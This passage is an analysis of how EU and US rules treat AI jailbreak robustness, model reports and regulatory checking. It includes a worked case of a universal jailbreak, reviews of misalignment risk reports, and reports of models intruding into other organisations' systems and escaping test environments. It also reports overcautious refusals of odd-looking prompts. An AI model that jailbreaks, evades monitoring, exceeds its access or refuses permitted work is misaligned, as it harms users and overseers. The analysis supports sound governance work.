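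Suppose a provider argues that its model is safe because experts need at least 40 hours to jailbreak it and the company closes suspicious accounts within a day. It could list two conditions that would invalidate this argument: somebody publishes a working universal jailbreak, or account closures start to take longer than a week. The AI Office could later check whether either had happened. A provider that wrote only "if circumstances change materially" would give the Office nothing to check. The Code doesn't specify how precise the conditions must be, so their precision will depend largely on whether the Office sends vague ones back.

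Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, the provider must describe all its safety mitigations, how they meet the requirement to be sufficiently robust, and their limitations. The Code's example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make such behaviour harder to spot later. The provider must also compare the risk with its mitigations in place to the risk when testers bring out the model's full capabilities. A reader can use the difference to judge how much the case for release depends on the mitigations.

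#### What five samples can reveal

For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which let the AI Office see what the provider counted as a refusal or a successful attack. Five samples are enough to show how a test works, but they will usually miss an uncommon fault, such as grading software that occasionally marks harmful answers in a jailbreak test as harmless.

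| Share of outputs graded wrongly | Chance that five samples include at least one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 59 |
| 20% | 67% | 14 |
| 50% | 97% | 5 |

The provider chooses the first five sample conversations itself, and five are too few to show whether it chose them at random. The AI Office can request a "sufficiently large number" of further samples. It should do so whenever a result is close to the provider's limit for successful attacks, because an error of 1% can matter a great deal when that limit is 0.5%.

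#### Outside reports, updates and publication

Under Measure 7.4, the provider must include any available reports from its independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publication. The provider must also explain its choice of evaluators or, if it used none, show that one of the exemptions applied.

The provider must update the Model Report when something materially undermines the justification. Grounds include new tools for the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the provider changes the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. For each of its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the provider will release a more capable one within a month, or the model counts as similarly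 safe or safer. Each updated report must include a changelog.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires, and doesn't have to approve it before the model goes on sale. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim one. The interim report must contain the justification but can omit the description of mitigations and their limitations. The Office may need that description most in those three weeks, since the disputed bypass of Claude Fable 5 came to light within three days of the launch.

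Providers must keep detailed records of evaluations and mitigations for at least 10 years after release and supply them on request. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out sensitive details. Outsiders therefore have to judge the system mainly from system cards, summaries and reports that companies publish voluntarily.

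### OpenAI's published account

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the Code and Californian law. It is the public summary of the fuller framework that the Code requires. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and when that reasoning might fail, which matches Measure 7.2. The section on safety mitigations is about a page long and has no test results.

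Some of the wording in OpenAI's summary is weaker than the Code's. OpenAI commits to "appropriate" mitigations that take account of how it releases a model, which closely follows Measure 5.1, but it omits the measure's wording on robustness under adversarial pressure. The summary mentions stress tests of safeguards only as something outside experts' input "may include". It also sets out no risk tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach there exploratory. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks for which the Code requires tiers.

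OpenAI's rule on six-monthly updates also differs from the Code's. OpenAI will decide at each interval whether its most capable models need an updated report, and considers none necessary if a model's capabilities "have not materially changed". The Code's exemption is narrower, because the model's tendencies and its affordances, such as access to tools, must also be unchanged. If OpenAI gave an existing model access to users' bank accounts, the model would be no more capable but could do far more harm. OpenAI says elsewhere in the summary that it will update a report when new integrations materially increase risk, so this change would probably lead to an update, though a smaller change might not.

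None of this proves a breach, because the AI Office has access to the full framework and the public doesn't. But anyone who wants to know how well OpenAI's mitigations resist attack has to read its system cards. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, refers readers to the same documents. It describes testing before release, outside red-teamers and a programme that gives vetted security professionals access to advanced cyber models. It gives no attack success rates or known weaknesses, so it is useful as a guide to OpenAI's other documents but not as evidence that the mitigations work.

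### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its own safety policy. The second is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Much of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. A section on limitations then covers ways the argument could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Dividing the argument into claims lets a critic accept one and dispute another.

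METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed several of these reports. Its reviews cover misalignment and the automation of research, not jailbreaks, but they are the best public evidence of what happens when a qualified outsider checks a developer's written case for safety.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version to resemble the later one. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The report was three months old by then, so the criticism came too late for decisions based on it, though it could help with the next report.

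The October review is the most relevant to mitigations. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

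Anthropic and its reviewers therefore reached the same conclusion for different reasons. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, the conclusion could be wrong for the next, more capable model, even if every safeguard remains as effective. Measure 7.2 requires a provider to state this kind of condition in its Model Report.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for the Code's rule that the AI Office gets unredacted reports.

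The terms of the reviews have also changed. In October Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, Anthropic could remove only non-public information. METR could disclose whether anything had been removed and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also had much more information, including extensive internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

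On 15 October, shortly before either review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six people from METR company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic has no veto over their published analysis, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026, in Japanese). The October review still followed older terms because its reviewers had started work before the announcement. The new access makes METR a much better-informed critic, but it still depends on Anthropic's consent, and people who work inside a company every day may find it harder to stay detached from it.

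### Why reports on biological risk are hard to compare

A regulator that receives reports from several providers also needs to compare them. In October 2026, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk.

OpenAI's framework illustrates the problem with baselines. For one of its tiers, it measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. UK AISI's study of virus-recovery protocols compared people using models with people using only the internet. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 20% with today's internet and 40% with the model. The model makes success four times as likely by the first comparison and twice as likely by the second. Both figures are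 correct, but if two providers each reported a different one, a reader might wrongly conclude that one model was twice as dangerous as the other.

GovAI also found that evaluations mostly cover the public version of a model. They less consistently cover trusted access programmes, in which a provider relaxes its safeguards for vetted users such as biologists. For example, if a provider switches off a filter for a vetted account and somebody steals that account, the filter won't block the thief's requests, even if it blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests from the public. The Code requires a Model Report to describe the different versions of a model and how their mitigations differ, but this description cannot replace testing the version with fewer safeguards.

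The third problem is that the AI Office can see little of how providers monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk. GovAI makes nine recommendations, including a standard format for reporting uplift, reports on how well safeguards resist biological misuse, and a specified response for each capability threshold. Some of these would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revision of the Code. A common format would be worth the effort even if providers kept their own thresholds, because the Office could see when two companies drew different conclusions from similar results.

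Standardised numbers wouldn't reveal every choice behind a report. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's capability tests for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks it refused. If Astra solved 60 of 100 tasks, refused 20 and failed 20, its score would be 80% under this rule and 60% if refusals counted as failures. This is the cautious choice for a test of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that OpenAI presents such choices as technical details in the system card, and that the Code doesn't require providers to identify them as judgements.

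Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where providers make such judgements, and require each provider to record its decision and reasons at every point. This would make outliers easy to find. It would also add paperwork to a system that already produces reports of nearly 200 pages, so the list would have to be short.

### Who checks in the EU?

The first checks take place inside the company. Commitment 8 of the Code requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently assuring the management of systemic risk. One way to comply is to put monitoring under an executive who isn't also responsible for research or products. At OpenAI, the board of its Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. The European Commission's October 2026 report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*,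 says this commitment most needs clarification on how responsibilities are divided, and includes a detailed checklist for providers.

#### The Commission's powers

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, provides external oversight of providers. It can demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to take corrective measures, including restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

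Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with €100 million. Refusing a request for information is punishable by itself, wherever the company has its headquarters, so a provider can't protect a weak safeguard by withholding the test results.

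The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, says the Office was very cooperative before August. The requests show that it now expects finished documentation, but not how rigorously it will assess the answers. The separate inquiry into this summer's escapes from test environments is still the most demanding publicly known use of its powers.

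#### Enough people to do the checking?

In July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office expand its safety unit to 100 people and its whole implementation team to 200. They also wanted higher pay and faster recruitment, since the Office had to compete with the UK's institute, which had hired from the leading developers. A year later, the evaluation unit had 36 people.

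A team of that size can feasibly read the reports but not repeat the tests. If ten providers each released two models a year and the Office tested every model for the Code's four compulsory risks, it would have to run 80 evaluations. If each evaluation took four people 20 business days, the total would be 6,400 working days, about four-fifths of the roughly 7,900 that the unit's 36 people work in a year at 220 days each. That would leave little time for incidents, complaints or the reports themselves. The Office will have to choose a few results to verify and rely on outside experts for some of the work. According to Mätzler, it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

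#### Access to the models

A regulator also needs access to the models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners. The delay shows how long a public body may wait when it depends on a company's goodwill. It doesn't show that Anthropic obstructed a supervisor, because ENISA, unlike the AI Office, doesn't enforce the Act. Similarly, Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

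The AI Office is considering closer access through embedded evaluations, in which evaluators work inside a provider. It has invited participants to a workshop on the subject, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in the leading companies. Embedded staff could watch tests as they happen and ask for runs that the provider left out of its report. The obvious model is METR's position at Anthropic. Unlike METR, though, the Commission can impose fines, so providers might be less open with its evaluators. The Commission would have to decide whether its embedded staff should also be its investigators.

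#### Signatories and everyone else

The Code's duties apply only to companies that have signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must deliver Model Reports but find its own way to meet the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta signed no chapter. It must still have the Annex XI records ready and show that it complies with Article 55, but it has not committed to attaching five samples or listing the conditions that would undermine its case.

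In practice, the gap between signatories and non-signatories may be smaller than it looks. GovAI notes that the Code also informs how the Commission assesses the alternative methods non-signatories use. If Meta submitted a safety case that didn't describe the limitations of its mitigations, the AI Office could obtain that description through an information request. The main difference is that signatories send the report unprompted, while the Office has to know what to request from everyone else.

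### Who checks in the United States?

NIST doesn't inspect companies' records under the Profile. A customer can require records in a contract, and a court may consider them in a lawsuit, but the Profile itself doesn't require companies to keep any.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, makes the Profile relevant to legal liability. It prohibits certain practices, such as developing an AI system intended to encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. The state's attorney general enforces it and must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

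Compliance with the Profile is a defence only if the company also discovered the violation through its own internal review. The company must substantially comply with the latest version of the Profile or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The law gives a separate defence to a company that discovers a violation through testing, including adversarial testing and red-teaming, whether or not it complies with the Profile.

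A company that wants to use the first defence would need evidence of compliance, so the Profile's recommendations on records have some practical force. Test histories, instructions to red-teamers and lists of unmeasured risks would help to provide that evidence. It is unclear how much compliance counts as substantial, since NIST doesn't expect any organisation to carry out all 212 actions. Because the law refers to the latest version of the Profile, the Texas standard will change when NIST revises it, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

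The defence sensibly rewards companies for looking for problems, but it is likely to have little effect on robustness. The Texas law mostly concerns intentional misconduct, so a company that meant no harm would often not need a defence if its chatbot were jailbroken.

### Does documentation make mitigations better?

Preparing records for someone else can lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and identified three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while preparing material for METR, staff discovered transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

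Anthropic, not METR or a regulator, found the fourth incident, because an outsider was going to receive the data and the set had to be complete. This is one case at one company, but it's plausible that preparing data for an outsider can expose mistakes, as preparing accounts for an auditor does. The second search also improved on the first by covering far more of the company's testing.

The blog post on Anthropic's August report describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, one of the filters that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk as a result. For most of a year, a written account of the company's safeguards could have described a filter that wasn't fully working. The Code's requirement to describe every mitigation would not by itself have exposed the gap, because finding it required someone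 to send test requests through the live system and check that the filter caught them.

A provider can also write a complete set of documents without having any mitigations. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does this openly, as a template based largely on the Code and written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. Templates save small companies a lot of work and make providers less likely to forget a subject. But they also mean that the AI Office can learn very little about a company from a well-organised framework.

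Documentation seems to improve mitigations when it gives an outsider something to test. The raw transcripts for METR did this, and a random sample, a precise condition for failure or a list of a filter's known gaps would too. General descriptions of policies and committees do not, although the AI Office needs some of them to know whom to contact. By this standard, the Code's requirements are better than those of Annex XI or the Profile, but the most useful ones depend on follow-up. Five samples reveal little unless the Office requests more, and a condition for failure has no effect unless someone checks whether it has been met.

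Nobody has yet directly measured whether Model Reports improve safeguards. Safeguards against biological misuse became much harder to break during 2025, but this happened before the Commission could enforce anything, so the improvement can't be credited to the reports. The AI Office will soon be able to run a better test, because it will have successive versions of each report with their changelogs. For every safeguard failure that comes to light over two years, it could check whether the provider had already listed that weakness or a condition that covered it. If most failures were missing from the reports, providers would be documenting the weaknesses they already understood and overlooking the ones that mattered.

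## How would each document treat the same weakness?

If someone found a universal jailbreak after a model's release, a signatory to the Code would have to reassess the model and send the AI Office an updated Model Report, even if nobody had been harmed. A provider bound only by Article 55 of the AI Act would have to reduce the risk, but would not have to tell the AI Office anything until asked. NIST's Profile would recommend recording the weakness and fixing it. A certificate of perturbation robustness would remain valid, because the jailbreak would change the input by more than the distance the certificate covers.

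### A hypothetical case

Suppose that on Monday 11 January 2027 a company releases a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The model can give substantial help with cyberattacks, but the company considers it safe because its refusals and a prompt filter have withstood expert testers. On Monday 1 February, an outside researcher shows the company a 300-word passage that gets the model to help with nearly any cyberattack when pasted in front of a request. Nobody is known to have used the passage to do harm.

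The last three rows of the table each change one fact.

| | Perturbation standard | The Profile | Article 55 alone | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the discovery triggers | Nothing | A near-miss record and a repair, both voluntary | Duty to assess and mitigate the risk | New risk assessment, and restriction or withdrawal if necessary |
| Deadline | None | Set by the company | None stated | "Reasonable" time to update the report, then five business days to deliver it |
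| Document that changes | None | Near-miss log and system inventory | Technical documentation | Model Report, and possibly the Framework |
| Who outside the company learns of it | Nobody | Whoever the company chooses to tell | AI Office, if it asks | AI Office |
| If the company does nothing | Certificate stays valid | No penalty | Commission can investigate, restrict the model or impose a fine | Same powers, but a breach is easier to prove |
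| Jailbreak contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach | Nothing | Review of the response; report only if another law requires it | Report without undue delay, if the breach led to a listed harm | First report within five days |
| Model's weights are public | Nothing | Tell users about the problem and any workaround | Same duty, but no way to repair existing copies | New assessment if the case for release relied on refusals |
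| Model is part of a high-risk medical system | Nothing | Tell the device maker | Model provider's duties unchanged | Model provider's duties unchanged; no explicit duty to warn the device maker |

### Why the certificate stays valid

Suppose the company had followed the ISO/IEC standard for the small classifier that filters prompts, and had proved for each of 500 sample prompts that the classifier's output stays the same when an attacker replaces, adds or deletes up to two words. The researcher's passage adds 300 words, so it doesn't contradict any of the 500 proofs.

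Choosing a larger distance wouldn't solve this. With 300 changes, an attacker could turn almost any short prompt into any other, including a harmful request into a harmless one. A filter that classified all of these prompts the same way would be useless.

The attack didn't affect the certificates, but if the company retrained the filter to block the passage, it would have to run all 500 proofs again for the new weights.

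### What the company could keep to itself

Under the Profile, the company would record the discovery as a near miss rather than an incident, because it hasn't contributed to any harm. NIST also recommends listing known issues in an inventory of the organisation's systems (GV-1.6-003). It recommends giving stakeholders a timeline for repairs (MG-2.4-003), but only for problems that trigger the company's incident response, and the company decides which ones do. The company could therefore still be following the Profile if it logged the passage, took three months to block it and told nobody.

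A voluntary reporting channel would suit this situation, since the company has useful information to share but no incident to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine how the United States could set up AI incident reporting. It covers near misses and voluntary channels as well as mandatory thresholds.

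Article 55 doesn't require a serious incident report here either, but the company must still mitigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The passage makes harm more likely as soon as someone finds it, so the duty applies before anyone is harmed. The company would also need to correct its technical documentation, which now overstates how well its safeguards work, though the AI Office would see the correction only if it asked.

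The company might argue that one jailbreak doesn't make the risk unacceptable. The European Commission's guidelines explain how it will enforce the rules, but it acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A non-signatory therefore has more room to dispute what it must do, and how soon, than a company that has accepted the Code's more detailed commitments.

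The researcher could also go to the AI Office directly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a complaint tool that anyone can use to report suspected violations within the Office's remit. The researcher would need to show that the model had a weakness and also suspect that the company had broken the law. A violation would be hard to argue on 1 February and much easier to argue after two months without a repair.

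If the company did nothing and the AI Office found out, the Office would probably start with a request for information, as it did after last summer's agent incidents. A recall seems unlikely over one jailbreak that a new filter would stop, since a Commission spokesman said in September that recalls were a measure for extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

The greater difficulty for the EU is learning that a weakness exists. 高 reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A company may not publish a post about a jailbreak that caused no harm.

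### Is the discovery a near miss under the Code?

The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The company could argue that "ultimately" refers to a danger that has passed, but the passage still works on 1 February. It could also argue that a researcher's report shows its monitoring is working.

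This is better read as a near miss. The definition doesn't require anyone to have attempted an attack, and for three weeks any customer who found the passage could have used it. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The classification is provisional, though. The company should search its records for earlier uses of the passage, because an unnoticed attack could make this a serious incident.

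Calling it a near miss doesn't start a reporting deadline, but it gives the company a reason to re-examine its Model Report. It can also affect competitors, because the Code counts near misses involving a "similar model". If another signatory with a similar model learned of the passage, it would have to consider whether its own case for release still held. It could start by testing the passage on its own model, which would take a few minutes.

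### Does it undermine the Model Report?

It does in this case, because the company justified the release by arguing that its safeguards withstood attacks by experts, and the passage defeats those safeguards. Even if the company's safety margin allowed for some jailbreaks, it may not cover this many. If the margin assumed that 1% of attempts would succeed, and nearly all attempts with the passage do, the success rate is about 100 times what the company allowed for. If the margin were wide enough to cover that rate, the company would never have needed the safeguards to justify the release.

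If the company had instead justified the release by showing that the model knew too little to help a hacker, that justification would still hold. The same passage would get past the refusals, but the model would not produce anything dangerous.

The company must now repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse results that are still valid, such as its tests of the model's hacking ability. If the risk is unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary while it improves the safeguards. It may release a better filter before it finishes updating the Model Report, because the report must come first only when the company's own change triggers the update, and here the jailbreak triggered it. This is sensible, because waiting for the report would delay the repair.

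The Code doesn't say how many days a "reasonable" time allows. If retesting took 20 business days and internal approval another five, the company would have until 15 March to deliver the updated report, so the AI Office might not hear from it for six weeks. If the company had used the Code's extension for its original report, the Office might not have received the full description of the safeguards until 1 February, the day the researcher showed they didn't work.

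The Commission would have the same powers over a signatory that did nothing as over any other provider, because those powers come from the Act. But the AI Office would have better evidence against the signatory. If the signatory's Model Report had listed a universal jailbreak as a condition that would invalidate the report's reasoning, it would be hard for the signatory to argue later that the jailbreak didn't matter.

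### When can the researcher publish?

The Code's limit of 30 business days applies if the company gave the researcher access as an independent evaluator under Measure 3.5 and the researcher follows the company's disclosure procedure. Counted from 1 February, that period ends on 15 March.

A researcher who used an ordinary customer account has less protection. The researcher may be independent of the company, but Measure 3.5 refers to "the independent external evaluators", which most naturally means the ones the company has selected. The Code probably wouldn't stop the company from closing the researcher's account. It also wouldn't require the researcher to wait before publishing, so the passage could appear online on 2 February. Companies would therefore benefit from extending the same protection to anyone who follows their disclosure procedure.

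Even a selected evaluator may have to wait longer than 30 business days to publish. The Code allows this when it is exceptionally necessary, for example because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Publishing a passage that still worked would do so, but the reason for delay would normally disappear once the company had blocked the passage. Until then, the exception would be a weak reason to hold back a short statement that a universal jailbreak exists, provided the statement left out the passage and any hints about how it works.

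### If the jailbreak contributes to a cybersecurity breach

Suppose the company finds in its records on 10 February that someone used the passage to break into a software firm and copy its source code. If the breach is serious and the company has signed the Code, it has until 15 February to send its first report. The report must describe the chain of events, so the AI Office would learn about the jailbreak a month before the updated Model Report was due.

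A non-signatory could argue that it has nothing to report, because it's debatable whether copying code seriously harms property when the owner still has the original. If the intruder had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, both companies would have to report the incident.

The exemption for testing before release complicated the Hugging Face case, but neither company could rely on it here because the intruder misused a model that was already on the market.

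The Profile does not require reporting, so a company following it would have to notify an authority only if a law, such as one on data breaches, obliged it to.

### If the weights are public

A company that has published its model's weights can't search other people's computers for signs that someone has used the passage, so it may never find out whether the near miss became a serious incident.

The discovery might still affect the Model Report less than in the original case. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, so a sound justification would have had to rely on something else, such as the model's limited ability to help with an attack. The jailbreak wouldn't change that. If the company relied on refusals anyway, its justification was already flawed at release, and it should stop distributing the model while it reassesses the risk.

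Publishing the weights ends a signatory's duties under the Code's commitment on cybersecurity, because the weights no longer need protecting from theft. The signatory must still have robust safety mitigations, and the Code covers jailbreaks under that duty. Article 55(1)(d), which requires adequate cybersecurity, has no equivalent exemption for non-signatories. If Nolte and colleagues are right that this point covers jailbreaks, a non-signatory must also deal with the passage under it.

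The exception for delaying publication also becomes harder to apply. The passage will work on old copies indefinitely, so a company could claim that publishing it would always increase the risk. Since the Code describes longer delays as exceptional, the AI Office should reject an indefinite one, particularly if fine-tuning already gives attackers the same help. The Profile's advice is more practical. It recommends a plan for telling users when a system is withdrawn, "including for open-source models", with the reasons and any workarounds (MG-2.4-001).

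### If the model is part of a medical device

Suppose another company has built the model into a high-risk medical device that decides how soon a doctor should see each patient. A patient who types the passage into the symptom form can make the device follow their instructions and move them to the front of the queue.

The Act's robustness rule wouldn't yet require the device maker to prevent this, because Article 15 won't apply to such devices until August 2028. The model's provider would have the same duties as before, but queue-jumping at a clinic would rarely amount to a systemic risk.

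If somebody died because another patient had jumped the queue, the device maker and the model's provider would follow different reporting rules. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk devices apply, Article 73(10) will require the device maker to report only infringements of fundamental rights under the Act. It would report the death under the EU's separate rules for medical devices. If the model's provider had signed the Code and learned that its model was involved, it would have 10 days to report the death to the AI Office. The AI Office and the medical device authority would then have to compare their reports to see both what happened in the clinic and why the model followed the patient's instructions.

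The device maker would need to know about the jailbreak before any of this happened. The Code doesn't explicitly require model providers to warn the companies that use their models about a jailbreak, and the minimum information that providers must give those companies under Article 53 doesn't include known jailbreaks. NIST is clearer, since GV-2.1-001 recommends procedures for telling "downstream stakeholders" about incidents and performance. A warning could be more useful to the device maker than to the AI Office, because the device maker could add a check to the symptom form the same day.

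## What is lost without perturbation guarantees, and can they be regained?

Without perturbation guarantees, nobody can prove that a model will withstand a stated class of attacks. Researchers can regain such proofs for language models only for narrow classes, such as attacks that add a limited number of words to a prompt. The requirements also no longer cover ordinary robustness, which means that a model's answers stay equally good when an honest user misspells a question, rewords it or asks it in a new setting. Developers can measure this with random samples, but none of the three documents obliges them to.

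### How little the documents ask about ordinary robustness

In the Profile, NIST mentions prompt sensitivity as a problem for benchmarks and warns against extrapolating from narrow tests (MS-2.5-001). The warning is part of Measure 2.5, under which organisations should show that a system is valid and reliable and document how far its performance generalises. NIST lists six actions under this measure, covering extrapolation, the role of human expertise, citations, human-like interfaces, training data and guardrails. An organisation could complete all six without testing its chatbot on reworded questions.

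The Code lists "lack of performance reliability" only as a possible source of systemic risk, but prompt sensitivity can also distort risk assessments under the Code. Suppose a provider's risk tier for biology starts at a score of 60%, and a model scores 58% with one question format and 66% with another. A provider that tried only the first format would put the model in the wrong tier. The glossary on artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests rerunning evaluations under different conditions, including different prompts, as one way to show that results are valid. Providers therefore have a reason to measure prompt sensitivity on dangerous subjects, but not on everyday ones.

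### How stable are recent models?

Early measurements found that small changes to a prompt's formatting could greatly change a model's accuracy. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompts that varied only in details such as separators, capitals and spacing. In *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), changing the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt shifted accuracy by up to 30 points.

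Newer models do better but are still sensitive. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered standard benchmark questions in four ways. They changed words (for example, by adding typos or splitting a word in two), padded prompts with characters such as quotation marks, added context such as a persona, and had GPT-4o write paraphrases. A language model and expert annotators checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of the judged cases still contained everything needed to answer.

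| Model | Word changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of that kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. A typical user would see a smaller fall. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about two points. GPT-5 would probably have done better with more reasoning. The low figures for paraphrases may understate the fall, because language models tend to standardise the wording when they paraphrase, which could make a question easier.

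Small losses can still change how models rank. A single kind of alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. The effects of alterations also add up. When Romanou and colleagues applied two in a row to a small Qwen model, some pairs cut its accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%.

#### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found larger losses from typing errors. They took questions from four benchmarks and, in 10% of the words, replaced one character with a neighbour on the keyboard. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with its thinking mode on. The GPT-5.4 tests used only a 100-example subset, so part of the difference between the two modes may be chance.

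Experiments on open-weight models suggest that typos reduce performance because they change how words are split into tokens. A common word such as "problem" may be a single token, but "porblem" is split into fragments that were rare in the model's training data. Adding "um" or "you know", which leaves the other words whole, barely reduced performance.

Some of the accuracy loss comes from perturbations that change the problem itself, rather than from model errors. Swapping two characters can turn 48 into 84, which gives a maths problem a different correct answer. When a swap hit a number, open-weight models went from right to wrong on 77% of the maths problems, compared with 33% when it hit only words. A spell-checker can't repair such an error, because 84 is also a valid number.

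Repairing ordinary words is also risky. On one reading test, spell-checking recovered 30% of the lost accuracy when the typos came from hitting neighbouring keys, but lowered accuracy further when they came from swapping letters. When Zhu and colleagues had a small Llama model correct the prompt before answering, its accuracy on that test dropped from 73% to 13% because it had rewritten the passage the question was about.

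#### Refusals, reasoning and size

Safety training can reduce ordinary robustness. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested models on maths problems altered in 13 ways, some of which distorted the text. Average performance fell by 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus. Claude's drop was larger because it refused most prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The paper attributes this to safety training, which it says had led the model to mistake odd-looking text for an attack. A provider could count such refusals as robustness under the Code, even though they would leave a user who pastes in garbled text from a scanned document without an answer.

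Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably helps. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss in Brittlebench only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge how well a robot has carried out an instruction. When the instruction was paraphrased, reasoning made GPT-5.1's judgements more stable but Claude Sonnet 4.6's less stable. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) found that, among agents built on open-weight models, the larger models in a family were less stable under rewording.

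All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better.

### Is prompt sensitivity partly a scoring error?

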